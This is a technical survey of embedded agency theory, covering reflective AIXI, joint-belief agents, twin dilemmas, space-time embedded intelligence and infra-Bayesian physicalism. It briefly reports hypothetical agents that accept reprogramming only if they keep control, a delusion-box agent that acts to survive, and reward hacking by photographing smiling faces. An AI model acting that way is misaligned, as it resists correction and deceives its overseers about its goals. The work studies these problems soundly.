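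Kusum's theorem also covers rules that involve chance, and rules that only limit a probability to some range. For example, a rule might say that the right lever moves with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 when the light is on, and nothing about any other percept. If $d_t$ is the distance between the prediction at step $t$ and the permitted range, then

$$2\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Big]\ \le\ (K+C)\ln 2.$$

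With $K+C=20$, the squared distances add up to less than 7 on average, so the predictions must approach the range. An agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts could therefore learn how percepts follow from actions, even if its actions are incomputable.

On any sequence at all, Kusum proves, the reflective predictor is also calibrated. If it keeps predicting events with probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, then roughly 70 to 80% of those events happen in the long run. (The exact theorem gives less weight to predictions near the ends of the range.)

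Every hypothesis that we can compute from the predictor's probabilities belongs to the class, but it is unclear whether we can compute the whole class from them. Kusum constructs a modified predictor for which we can. The modified predictor stores each hypothesis's probabilities in the predictions it makes after certain histories, each consisting of a run of ones followed by a single zero. No sequence begins with more than one of these histories, so at most one prediction changes along any sequence, and the modified predictor gives every string at least a third of its original probability.

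### Which oracle?

There are many reflective oracles, and no known reason to prefer one. For example, suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each gets 1 if both step left or both step right and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria: both go left, both go right, or both choose at random and collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that each Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If the robots share an oracle, that oracle determines in advance which equilibrium they play.

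The choice also affects what the robots believe. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a machine never outputs anything, an oracle may complete it in any way. For any probability distribution over sequences, some reflective oracle therefore makes it computable. An oracle could encode the results of every future lottery in its completion of one short program. It could even encode the answers to the halting problem, although Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can solve it with every reflective oracle.

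This freedom affects what the agent predicts will happen after an anvil falls on it. Completion, like normalising, removes the missing probability that could represent death. Suppose a program simulates the robot's room and stops printing when the anvil lands. One reflective oracle could complete the output with a reward of 1 forever, and another with a reward of 0 forever. A program that explicitly prints zero rewards after the anvil lands makes the same predictions under every oracle, but the agent also gives weight to completions that nobody chose for their plausibility.

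Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that the assumption might also suit members of a shared culture or parts of one mind.

### Could it believe that its policy will change?

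Reflective AIXI can exactly model a second robot that shares its design and has an anvil above it. Whether it can apply that model to itself is less clear. Leike and colleagues keep Hutter's treatment of actions as inputs, which they describe as "only contextual". Their results don't address what happens if something overwrites the agent's own policy, but we can work out what the hypothesis class allows.

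To count as an environment, a program that simulates the workbench, the robot and its chip has to accept the agent's actions as inputs. If the simulated arm always follows these inputs, the robot expects to keep control after the anvil has crushed the chip. If the arm always follows the simulated chip, the inputs have no effect. A third kind of program has the arm follow the inputs until something damages the chip, after which the damage determines what the arm does. This is Wyeth's interference function again, and AIXI's class already contains the computable cases.

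The oracle adds to the agent's hypothesis class interference that depends on what the agent itself would choose. AIXI may have no exact hypothesis for an electrode that changes a stored percept. A machine with the oracle can compute what reflective AIXI would do after the altered history, so reflective AIXI's class includes this tampering. It also includes a fault that makes the chip do the opposite of what it would otherwise do.

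Wyeth's theorem about interference doesn't carry over directly, because his recalculating agent needs a deterministic policy, one that gives exactly one action for each history. Leike and colleagues note that a machine with a reflective oracle typically can't compute a deterministic optimal policy, because it breaks ties at random. If the robot recalculates after a tie, it might get a different action from the one it chose, and it could mistake its own random choice for tampering.

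The row of maxima also remains. Reflective AIXI can expect the world to ignore its choices, but it can't expect to choose differently. This may not matter for the reward it predicts. Suppose engineers offer the robot a new program. If the robot keeps control of the arm, its reward rises from 6 to 7 a day, but if the new program takes over, it falls to 4. With a probability $p$ of losing control, the offer is worth

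$$4p+7(1-p)=7-3p,$$

so the robot accepts only if $p$ is below 1/3. It doesn't need to picture a change in its own policy to refuse. But the value of $p$ still depends on how many extra bits it takes to say that what happens to other robots' chips also applies to the one its inputs control, and the oracle doesn't settle that.

### Does this count as embedded?

In slides for their 2015 talk, Fallenstein and colleagues say it seems "like a pretty fundamental flaw" in AIXI that its environments can't contain equally powerful systems, and if that is the flaw, they fixed it. Wyeth and Hutter go further, calling reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They add that its hypothesis class can contain its true environment, so there is no reason to treat its own actions as if an adversary had chosen them, as the results about joint AIXI do.

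By other standards, reflective AIXI is still a Cartesian agent. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to obtain a grain of truth, but they count an agent as embedded only if it treats itself as part of the environment. Reflective AIXI has hypotheses in which a machine just like it is part of the environment, but it always treats its own next action as a free input. It also differs from Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, whose head is much smaller than her world. Reflective AIXI is as powerful as the worlds it considers, and the oracle gives it the probabilities of every machine in them, so it doesn't have to compute them itself.

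Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had claimed less for the oracle. Real agents have limited computing power and are not cleanly separated from their surroundings. The three researchers hoped to learn which difficulties come from each problem by studying ideal agents that have only the second. Wyeth and Hutter concede that assuming unlimited computation is a serious limitation. An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from a faster chip, so they consider it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat a chance to improve itself.

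## How should an agent choose once it counts itself as part of the universe?

Reflective AIXI can have exact hypotheses about machines like itself, but its own next action is still an input from outside. Meulemans and colleagues remove that input by making each hypothesis a complete universe, which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

### Universes as hypotheses

A universe $\lambda$ gives a probability to every history, whether the history ends with a percept or an action. Let $h$ be the history so far. The probability that action $a$ and then percept $e$ come next splits into two factors:

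$$\lambda(ae\mid h)=\lambda(a\mid h)\;\lambda(e\mid ha).$$

The first factor describes what the agent does and the second how the rest of the world responds. AIXI's environments contain only the second.

The agent's joint belief is a mixture of universes, $\rho=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda$. It updates the weights twice per step, once on its own action and once on the percept:

$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid hae)=w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid ha)}{\rho(e\mid ha)}.$$

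Meulemans and colleagues call $\rho(a\mid h)$ the agent's self-model. Joint AIXI updates in the same way, but its ordinary universal prior has no room for the agent itself. Here an oracle provides the room. (The true universe now includes the agent, so a designer who changes the agent's prior also changes the truth that the agent has to learn.)

Suppose the robot at the workbench is unsure whether anvils crush machines like the ones around it, and whether it would itself go on to press the button after an anvil hit it. It starts with these weights:

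| | Robot stops acting | Robot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Anvils crush machines | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Anvils are harmless | 0.05 | 0.65 |

At first it assigns a probability of 0.7 to carrying on. Seeing anvils crush twenty other machines rules out the bottom row and raises the probability that the robot would stop acting from 0.3 to $0.25/0.30\approx0.83$. Self-AIXI could start with the same totals, but because its mixtures are separate, it would still assign 0.7 to carrying on after seeing the same evidence.

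To measure this link, Meulemans and colleagues compare the weight of a universe with the weight it would have if its policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ were independent:

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

For the top left universe this is $\log_2(0.25/0.09)$, or about 1.5 bits. The weighted average over all four universes is 0.43 bits, which is the mutual information between policy and environment, or how much the agent learns about one from knowing the other. If $S$ is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a Cartesian one.

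A link can speed up learning. If the top left universe is the true one, the agent's total prediction error is guaranteed to be at most 2 bits with joint beliefs and at most about 3.5 bits with separate ones. The actual errors may be equal, but averaged over universes according to the prior, joint beliefs never give worse predictions than separate ones.

### Planning with a self-model

The agent has a choice of two planning rules. The first, the embedded best response, replaces the self-model with a candidate policy $\pi$ and gives a run of actions and percepts the probability

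$$\rho^{\pi}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,\rho(e_k\mid h_ka_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the history before step $k$. It then follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. This brings back the row of maxima, since the agent expects to take the best action at every later step whatever its self-model predicts.

The second rule looks only $k$ steps ahead. It treats the next $k$ actions as free and uses the self-model for everything after that. For $k=1$, an action is worth

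$$Q(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V_\rho(hae)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the next reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V_\rho$ is the expected value of acting as the self-model predicts from then on. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts values on the same scale as rewards, so a reward of 6 units every day forever has a value of 6. This is Self-AIXI's rule with joint beliefs.

Cole Wyeth independently arrived at a similar design in *Unbounded Embedded Agency: AEDT w.r.t. rOSI* (2025), which combines action-evidential decision theory (AEDT) with Solomonoff induction using a reflective oracle (rOSI). Meulemans and colleagues also study this combination, along with a version that uses a different oracle.

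Both designs predict the result of an action by conditioning on it, so their choices are evidential. In a class of deterministic universes, considering "left" rules out every universe in which the agent goes right at this point. The agent chooses the action for which the remaining universes are best on average. A causal agent would update its weights on percepts alone and treat its action as an intervention from outside. Wyeth and Hutter showed that joint AIXI, repaired in this way, learns the copying world again.

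### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The two rules disagree when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Let $q$ be the probability that the twin's move matches the agent's, whichever move that is. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q+5(1-q)$, so the agent should cooperate if

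$$3q>5-4q,\qquad\text{that is, if } q>\tfrac57\approx0.71.$$

It doesn't need to be 71% sure that it faces a copy, because an unrelated opponent may match its move by luck. Say it gives probability $\alpha$ to a copy, and thinks an unrelated opponent would cooperate with probability $c$. Cooperating is then worth $3\alpha+3(1-\alpha)c$ and defecting $1+4(1-\alpha)c$, so it cooperates if

$$\alpha>\frac{1+c}{3+c}.$$

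For $c=\tfrac12$, the threshold is $3/7$ (about 43%), which gives the same match probability of $5/7$. The threshold is $1/3$ for an opponent who would otherwise surely defect.

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated version with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Neither player knows at first that the other is a copy, and each cares only about the current round. The players have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, and every round gives them more evidence that they are copies.

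The same thing happens with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let $\alpha$ start at 0.2. Suppose that a policy drawn at random from the prior defects in the first round with probability 0.5, in the first two with probability 0.3 and in the first three with probability 0.2, as long as its opponent defects too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k},$$

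where $m_k$ is the probability that a random policy would have defected in all $k$ rounds. A copy's moves match automatically, while an unrelated opponent's have to match by coincidence.

| Round | Probability of a copy | Needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Both agents defect twice and then cooperate in round 3. Their moves match again, which raises the probability that the opponent is a copy to 0.71, and they cooperate from then on. If the opponent had been an unrelated machine that always defects, the agent would have got 0 instead of 1 in round 3. The mismatch would have ruled out that the opponent was a copy, and the agent would have defected in every later round.

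A weak enough prior belief in a copy leads to defection forever. Let $m$ be the prior weight of all the policies that never stop defecting against a defector. With these payoffs, the agents eventually cooperate only if $\alpha$ is above $m/(2+m)$. For $m=0.2$ that is 1/11, or about 9%. (With the original payoffs the threshold is $m/(1+m)$, here about 17%.)

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say the agent can't influence what its twin does. If the twin cooperates with probability $c$, defecting is worth $1+4c$ and cooperating is worth $3c$, so defecting is better for every $c$. The repeated game even supports this view, because in each of its possible universes the two players choose their moves independently, given the history. The moves are linked only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in.

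Meulemans and colleagues accept that the link is informational, but answer that the shared program is a common cause of both moves, which a causal agent ignores when it predicts its twin. If the agent is certain that it faces a copy, the causal calculation compares cases that can't occur, such as a defector facing a cooperating copy of itself. In this game, evidential agents get 3 each and causal agents get 1 each.

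They also chose the evidential rule because it allows new ways to cooperate, and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. These are reasons to study the rule but don't show that it is rational.

The twin game is also the most favourable case for the evidential rule, because the agent's decision procedure is the common cause of both choices. An agent following the rule responds the same way to any other correlation, which is why joint AIXI dropped the anvil where a causal robot with the same information would have stayed at the bench.

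Meulemans and colleagues show that a Cartesian agent, which doesn't count itself as part of the universe, can also learn to cooperate with its twin if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. They call this hypothesis causally incorrect and find it hard to justify giving it much weight. But copying a move takes only a short program, so AIXI might give the hypothesis a fair amount of weight.

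### Does a simplicity prior expect twins?

The agent's behaviour in these games depends on how much weight it gives to universes in which it resembles something else. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always has positive mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, whatever the reference machine, and that it includes universes in which the similarity is as high as you like. This is because a program containing two similar agents can describe what they share once. If the agent's design takes 300 bits, describing two copies takes little more than 300 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of this size takes about 600.

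They take this as a reason for a large $\alpha$, but the comparison is with one particular unrelated opponent, and the weights of the enormous number of possible opponents add up. $\alpha$ depends roughly on how many more bits it takes to say "the same program again" than to say "now read another program". If the difference is 5 bits, the odds of a copy are about 1 to 32, so $\alpha$ is about 3%. That is below the 9% threshold in the example, so the twins would defect forever. The theorem guarantees some mutual information, but it may be small, and it may come from features of the programs that are unrelated to the opponent's next move.

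### The reflective universal inductor

The agent uses the mixture $\rho$ to choose its actions, so its true universe can be in the class only if machines in the class can consult $\rho$. A reflective oracle makes this possible because it answers questions about every machine, and one of those machines computes $\rho$.

Meulemans and colleagues propose a second oracle, which answers questions only about the mixture. Given a history $h$, a bit $b$ and a threshold $p$, it reports whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ is greater than $p$. As with a reflective oracle, the definition is circular, because the machines in the mixture may consult this same oracle, and the oracle may answer at random when $\rho(b\mid h) = p$. They prove that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, and call the resulting predictor the reflective universal inductor.

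A reflective oracle may split missing probability between the two outputs in any way, and the split affects the mixture. The inductor leaves missing probability out, as Solomonoff did. Meulemans and colleagues interpret it as the chance that the universe, including the agent, stops existing.

The inductor's drawback is a limit on queries, which the existence proof requires. Before a machine writes each bit, it must fix how many queries it will make, and it can't consult the oracle to choose that number. About ten queries are enough to find one probability to within a thousandth, but finding the exact value may take infinitely many.

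Planning therefore has to stop at a finite depth. With two actions and two percepts, there are about a million ten-step futures, and each further step multiplies the number by four. An agent with the inductor can plan to any fixed depth with a small error, and it can follow a schedule to increase the depth and shrink the error over its life. An agent with a reflective oracle has no such limit. Different agents can also use different priors with the same reflective oracle, whereas all users of an inductor share its prior.

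### What do such agents converge to?

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, as Meulemans and colleagues define it, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own joint beliefs, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to the histories the agents actually produce.

Agents using embedded best responses provably get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees every move. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, each agent's beliefs about the rest of the game are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The theorem assumes that every agent's mixture contains a grain of truth and gives every possible history a non-zero probability. In general environments with private observations, the agents approach a correlated version of the equilibrium, in which their different pasts act as private signals.

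The universal agents with a reflective oracle satisfy both conditions if the environment also runs on a machine with that oracle. Agents with the inductor reach approximate best responses if their planning depth grows without limit and their errors shrink to zero.

Planning to a fixed depth isn't enough. For every $k$, some computable environment and reference machine keep a $k$-step planner from ever reaching the best response to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. The proof also covers Self-AIXI, so it refutes the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy in all but exotic cases. Wyeth had pointed to the same failure in a proposal, but without a rigorous proof.

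In general environments, any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. As with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, these policies can include dropping an anvil on the agent's own head at step 10.

In an embedded equilibrium, a stricter concept, all agents use the same agreed distribution to work out how the others' policies would differ if their own were different. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. In repeated games with visible moves, the agents' play approaches an embedded equilibrium if they all have the same mixture.

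### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent can't treat its environment as a function from actions to results. Such a function has a value for every action, but a universe in which the agent certainly goes left may not specify what would happen if it went right.

The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it is certain that it will take the five. To work out what taking the ten is worth, it has to divide the probability of taking the ten and getting some result by the probability of taking the ten. Both are zero, so the answer is undefined. If the agent then assumes that taking the ten would get it nothing, it takes the five and never sees anything that contradicts the assumption.

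Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero with the condition that every history has a non-zero probability. A single universe of random coin flips in the class is enough to satisfy it. This makes the value of the ten well defined, but it doesn't make it right. Suppose the agent starts with three universes:

- it always takes the five (weight 0.999),
- it chooses at random, and the ten pays 10 (0.0002),
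- it chooses at random, and taking the ten pays 0 (0.0008).

Given that the agent takes the ten, only the two random universes remain, with odds of 1 to 4, so the ten is worth $0.2\times10+0.8\times0=2$. The agent therefore takes the five. Each time, both random universes lose half their weight relative to the first, but the odds between them stay the same, so the agent always values the ten at 2.

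The first universe gives taking the ten a probability of zero, so it has no influence on the value of that action, even if it describes money very well. In AIXI's class, the same description of money would be an environment, and it would apply to both actions.

The problem returns when beliefs converge to certainty. Meulemans and colleagues then define the missing values through a sequence of beliefs in which the probability of the unlikely action shrinks to zero. Different sequences can converge to the same certainty but give different values. The ten might pay 10 throughout one sequence and 0 throughout another, so someone has to specify which sequence to use. In an embedded equilibrium, the agreed distribution determines the sequence.

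A robot that has worked safely for years may become almost certain that it never drops anvils. It then has to estimate the effect of dropping one using only the few universes where it would drop one. If those are mostly universes where robots drop anvils because doing so is rewarded, dropping one will look attractive. The robot's record of caution is evidence about its own policy and doesn't correct this estimate.

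### What can it predict about itself after an anvil?

After seeing anvils crush twenty other machines, the robot expects to carry on with probability 0.17. Suppose that pressing the button gives a reward of 10 a day, that dropping the anvil is not itself evidence either way, and that we can ignore the day it takes to fall. A one-step planner values dropping the anvil at about 1.7 a day and staying at the bench at 6, so it stays at the bench. Self-AIXI still assigns a probability of 0.7 to carrying on, so it values dropping the anvil at 7 and drops it.

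This is close to what critics of AIXI wanted. The robot has a hypothesis in which the anvil stops it from choosing, and it can learn from other machines that this hypothesis is true. But only part of the argument has a proof. If the robot's mixture has a grain of truth, it will come to predict its own actions correctly along the history that actually happens. In that history nothing has crushed its chip, so its prediction of what it would do after an anvil fell on it depends on how closely its prior links its own chip to the other machines. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some link between policy and environment exists. The weights in the table depend on the further assumption that this link is strong and covers chips and anvils.

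Deeper planning makes the prediction less useful, because the planner treats more of the later actions as free. Suppose the robot is sure that the anvil would crush its chip, and that a crushed chip sends a "press" signal by accident about once in 1,000 days. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner that looks $k$ days ahead imagines dropping the anvil on the first day and pressing the button on the other $k-1$. It values the anvil at roughly

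$$10\,(0.9-0.9^{k}).$$

For $k=1$ this is 0. For $k=11$ it is 5.9, just below the 6 the robot gets at the bench, and for $k=12$ it is 6.2, so the robot drops the anvil. The embedded best response, which has no depth limit, assigns the anvil a value of 9. These figures follow from the definitions, and they are a problem because the convergence theorem for agents with the inductor requires the depth to grow without limit.

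Like joint AIXI, the deep planner treats a later press as evidence of survival, so it overlooks universes that end between the anvil's fall and the robot's next action.

It does take the damage into account in a universe where the robot still sends the "press" signal after the anvil falls, but the arm no longer moves. An onlooker would see the same motionless arm in both cases, but here the damage is part of how the world responds to the robot's actions, as in Wyeth's interference function, and the anvil is worth 0 at every planning depth.

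## Can an agent be described as a piece of the world's own computation?

The universes in Meulemans and colleagues' theory generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. But actions and percepts still alternate, and someone has to decide beforehand which events count as actions and which as percepts. A falling anvil is neither, but it can change the machine that produces the actions and receives the percepts.

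Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the division between agent and world in two steps. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), the agent's source code is part of the world, which can read and change it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) describes the whole agent as a string of bits that the world runs.

### How the boundary disappears

"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" starts from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg derived from AIXI. The measure multiplies a policy's expected reward in each environment by a weight that is larger for simpler environments, then adds up the results. AIXI gets the highest possible score, partly because the measure doesn't limit an agent's computation and treats it as happening outside the world.

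Stuart Russell's older idea of bounded optimality puts a price on computation. Fix a particular computer and let each program run for, say, 0.01 seconds per step, with a default action if it hasn't chosen by then. The best agent is the program that does best on that computer. Orseau and Ring combine this with Legg's measure and let the program rewrite itself, so at each step it outputs an action and the program that will run next. (Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current goals.)

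Next they give the world access to the agent's memory. The agent proposes its next program, and the world returns the actual one, which may be different. Separate percepts then become unnecessary, because the world can show a robot a red lamp by writing "red" into the robot's memory. Seeing something and having one's code altered are now the same kind of event. The final step moves the processor, the only part still outside, into the world too.

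| Stage | What can change the program | What runs the program |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | nothing | an unlimited outside computer |
| Bounded and self-modifying | the program itself | an outside computer with limited time and memory |
| Space-embedded | the program and the world | an unlimited outside computer |
| Space-time-embedded | the world, which includes the program | the world |

Even the third stage limits what an agent can achieve, because the world can read the agent's code and base rewards on it. For every reward-seeking agent, there is a world that gives that agent's program a reward of 0 forever and every other program a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all worlds, even in the long run.

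Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked how agents modelled on AIXI would behave if the world could overwrite their code and they could control their own inputs through a "delusion box". Under reasonable assumptions, the reward maximiser acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box lets it maximise its reward and it only has to keep its code intact. This is nearly the opposite of dropping an anvil on its own head, but this agent already takes into account that the world can change its code.

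### The best string of bits

In the final version, $\pi_t$ is the agent's string of bits at step $t$, including its program and memory. The best agent is

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\Pi^l$ is the set of strings up to $l$ bits long, $\rho$ gives the probability of what the world turns the string into next, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The limit $l$ is how many bits the programmers are willing to write. Without it, the best initial string might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent can later grow as much as the world allows.

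AIXI's row of maxima has gone. The formula contains a single maximum, over the initial string, and from then on the world does whatever it does. Orseau and Ring put it this way: only the process that picks $\pi_1$, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice. (The programmers are part of the world as well, so their choice is in turn a product of its initial conditions.)

This fixes the mistake of the previous section's deep planner, which dropped the anvil because it treated later button presses as free choices. Under the new formula, a crushed chip sends the "press" signal only by accident, about once in 1,000 days, as it actually would. A string that drops the anvil earns about $10\times0.001=0.01$ a day and one that stays at the bench earns 6, so the formula selects the second.

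Orseau and Ring's example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Every cell follows the same rule, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The programmers fill in a square of $l$ cells, and the rest of the grid may start in any state. Utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy it. With $l=100$ there are about $10^{30}$ ways to fill the square, and the best is the one whose heart survives longest on average. That agent might detect gliders and dodge them, but it need not contain a description of its goal or even stay in the original square.

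### Does this leave anything to say about intelligence?

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the final version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. AIXI's definition implies that it learns to predict its percepts whenever its class of environments contains the true one. No comparable result follows from the definition of $\pi^*$, because whether the best string learns, plans or does nothing depends entirely on $\rho$, $u$ and $l$.

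Using a universal prior for $\rho$ doesn't obviously help. Suppose the string could be run in either of two worlds, one that runs the bits as written and one that flips every bit first. A good program for the first world probably won't work in the second. A universal prior includes a huge number of such worlds, and no programmer can write code without knowing what will run it. So $\rho$ must already contain a good deal of knowledge about the hardware and its surroundings. Orseau and Ring admit that we lack insight into $\rho$, and that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward from Russell's because it hides the interaction between agent and world.

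The formula therefore works better as a statement of the designers' problem than as a theory of how an agent should think. If the designers wrongly believe that anvils are harmless, the best string according to their beliefs may well drop one. Researchers can still use the formula to pose questions that AIXI's framework leaves out. For example, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a similar model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* to study agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can prove it safe.

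The boundary between agent and environment can also reappear as a special case. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers worlds like the Game of Life, which follow the same local rule everywhere, and places in them a small machine made of input, output and internal cells. If the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the machine's interior over some number of steps, the machine and its surroundings behave like an ordinary agent and environment. The interior of a 10 by 10 machine depends at each step on a ring of 44 surrounding cells, so all 44 must be inputs. A glider that wrecks the machine then arrives as an input, and the damage is a change in the machine's internal state. This restores the exchange of percepts and actions, but not the assumption in AIXI that nothing can alter how the agent chooses.

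### Soares's two problems

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that the formula requires a $\rho$ that already expresses our beliefs about the world, so it explains little about how an agent inside the world could form such beliefs. He wanted embedded counterparts of two problems that already have clean solutions when the agent is separate from the world. The first is Solomonoff's problem of predicting an outside world. Its embedded counterpart is naturalized induction, in which the agent must learn about the world that computes it. The second is Hutter's problem of acting on an outside world for reward, which becomes the problem of how an agent can achieve goals from inside the world.

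Soares lists three things needed to state the problem of naturalized induction precisely. The first is a set of possible worlds for a given program, presumably those that contain it, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a world to contain a program. The second is a way to score the agent, and it is unclear whether the agent should get credit for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict. The third is a simplicity weighting over possible realities, which may not all be Turing machines.

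His "Heating Up game" shows why the acting problem also needs to be restated. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can easily take one. It can also crack the box and take all ten, but only after a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Two robots could give the same correct answer, but the one that runs cool would get ten prizes and the one that runs hot would get none. No environment in AIXI's class can give them different results, because it receives only their actions. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the two robots are different strings, and the world that runs them also determines how much they heat up.

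The game also raises the question of what an agent "could have done". A deterministic world fixes the agent's action, so the actions the agent doesn't take are as hard to evaluate as taking the ten-dollar bill in the five-and-ten problem.

Specifying the agent's goal is a further difficulty. An agent rewarded for smiling faces on its video feed can put a photograph of them in front of the camera. To prevent this, one would define the goal in terms of the world. For example, the amount of diamond is roughly the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the agent may come to model the world as quantum fields, with nothing that corresponds exactly to an "atom". Soares calls the problem of finding the diamonds in such a model ontology identification.

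### Two machines in a grid

Even an agent with a perfect model of the world has to work out what that model predicts about its own experience. Suppose a 16 by 16 grid of cells with a simple law contains two identical machines running the same program, each with one cell as its eye. So far they have seen the same things. Tomorrow a red lamp will light in front of one eye and a green lamp in front of the other.

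One of the machines knows the law and the state of all 256 cells. It can predict everything that will happen in the grid, but not whether it will see red or green. Bensinger's bridge hypotheses connect the grid to what the machine sees. A complete hypothesis consists of a world and a rule such as "my percept is the colour of the cell in row 3, column 12". Specifying one cell out of 256 takes 8 bits. If both eyes take 8 bits to specify, the machine gives red and green equal probability, and it will learn which machine it is when it sees the colour tomorrow.

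Weighting locations by simplicity can give strange results, though. If one eye is in a corner, "the corner cell" might take only 3 bits, 5 fewer than the other eye's cell, so its rule gets $2^5=32$ times the weight. The other machine then assigns a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, to the colour it will actually see, although being in a corner has nothing to do with which machine it is. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) mentions duplication as a case in which ordinary physics alone does not determine first-person probabilities. *Law without law* (2017) avoids the bridge by applying Solomonoff induction directly to what the observer will see next and treating physics as something to derive from the answer.

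A bridge must also connect the agent's choices to the world, and the identical machines make this harder too. Suppose that before the lamps light, a door opens only if both machines push. Pushing costs each machine 1, and an open door gives each 5. An agent whose bridge connects its choice to one arm treats the other machine as part of the environment, whose action doesn't depend on that choice. If it thinks the other will push with probability $q$, pushing is worth $5q-1$, so it pushes only if $q$ is above 1/5. But the machines run the same program on the same history, so they either both push and get 4 each or both stay still and get 0.

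### Kosoy and Appel's case against bridges

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) want to do without bridge rules. They expect that in a realistic world the rule would take more bits to describe than the laws of physics, and that an agent whose prior penalizes the rule's length initially considers itself as likely to be a clump of dust as a robot.

A defender of Solomonoff can answer that a few hundred extra bits add only a few hundred bits' worth of mistakes for a predictor. Kosoy and Appel reply that extra bits can do much more harm to an agent that acts. An agent rewarded only for entering the right $n$-bit password needs on the order of $2^n$ attempts, about a thousand for 10 bits and a million for 20.

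Their next complaint applies directly to the anvil problem. When a towel covers the camera, the physical event is complicated, but a Cartesian agent can describe it briefly as "all the camera's pixels go black". It therefore takes few bits to add a rule under which something completely new happens once the pixels go black. An agent like AIXI would take such rules seriously, while anyone who thinks in terms of physics knows that a towel on a camera doesn't change the laws of nature. For the same reason, it takes few bits to add a rule under which a robot's inputs become wonderful after its head is crushed.

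They add that a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favor a theory for explaining how the agent came to exist. A more speculative worry is that a powerful agent in some hypothetical universe could simulate the robot's surroundings with a simpler bridge rule, and so convince the robot that it lives in the simulation.

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, an earlier framework of theirs for agents whose true world may be too complicated to be among their hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is one probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a whole set of them, and the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. If losses are given by a function $f$, the loss under a set $\Theta$ is

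$$\Theta(f)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sum_x\theta(x)\,f(x).$$

Suppose the robot at the workbench counts a reward of 10 a day as a loss of 0 and no reward as a loss of 1, so staying at the bench has a loss of 0.4. If a Bayesian robot thinks the anvil would crush it with probability 0.35, its expected loss from dropping the anvil is 0.35. This is less than 0.4, so it drops the anvil. An infra-Bayesian robot might know only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.9. It plans for the worst case, 0.9, and stays at the bench.

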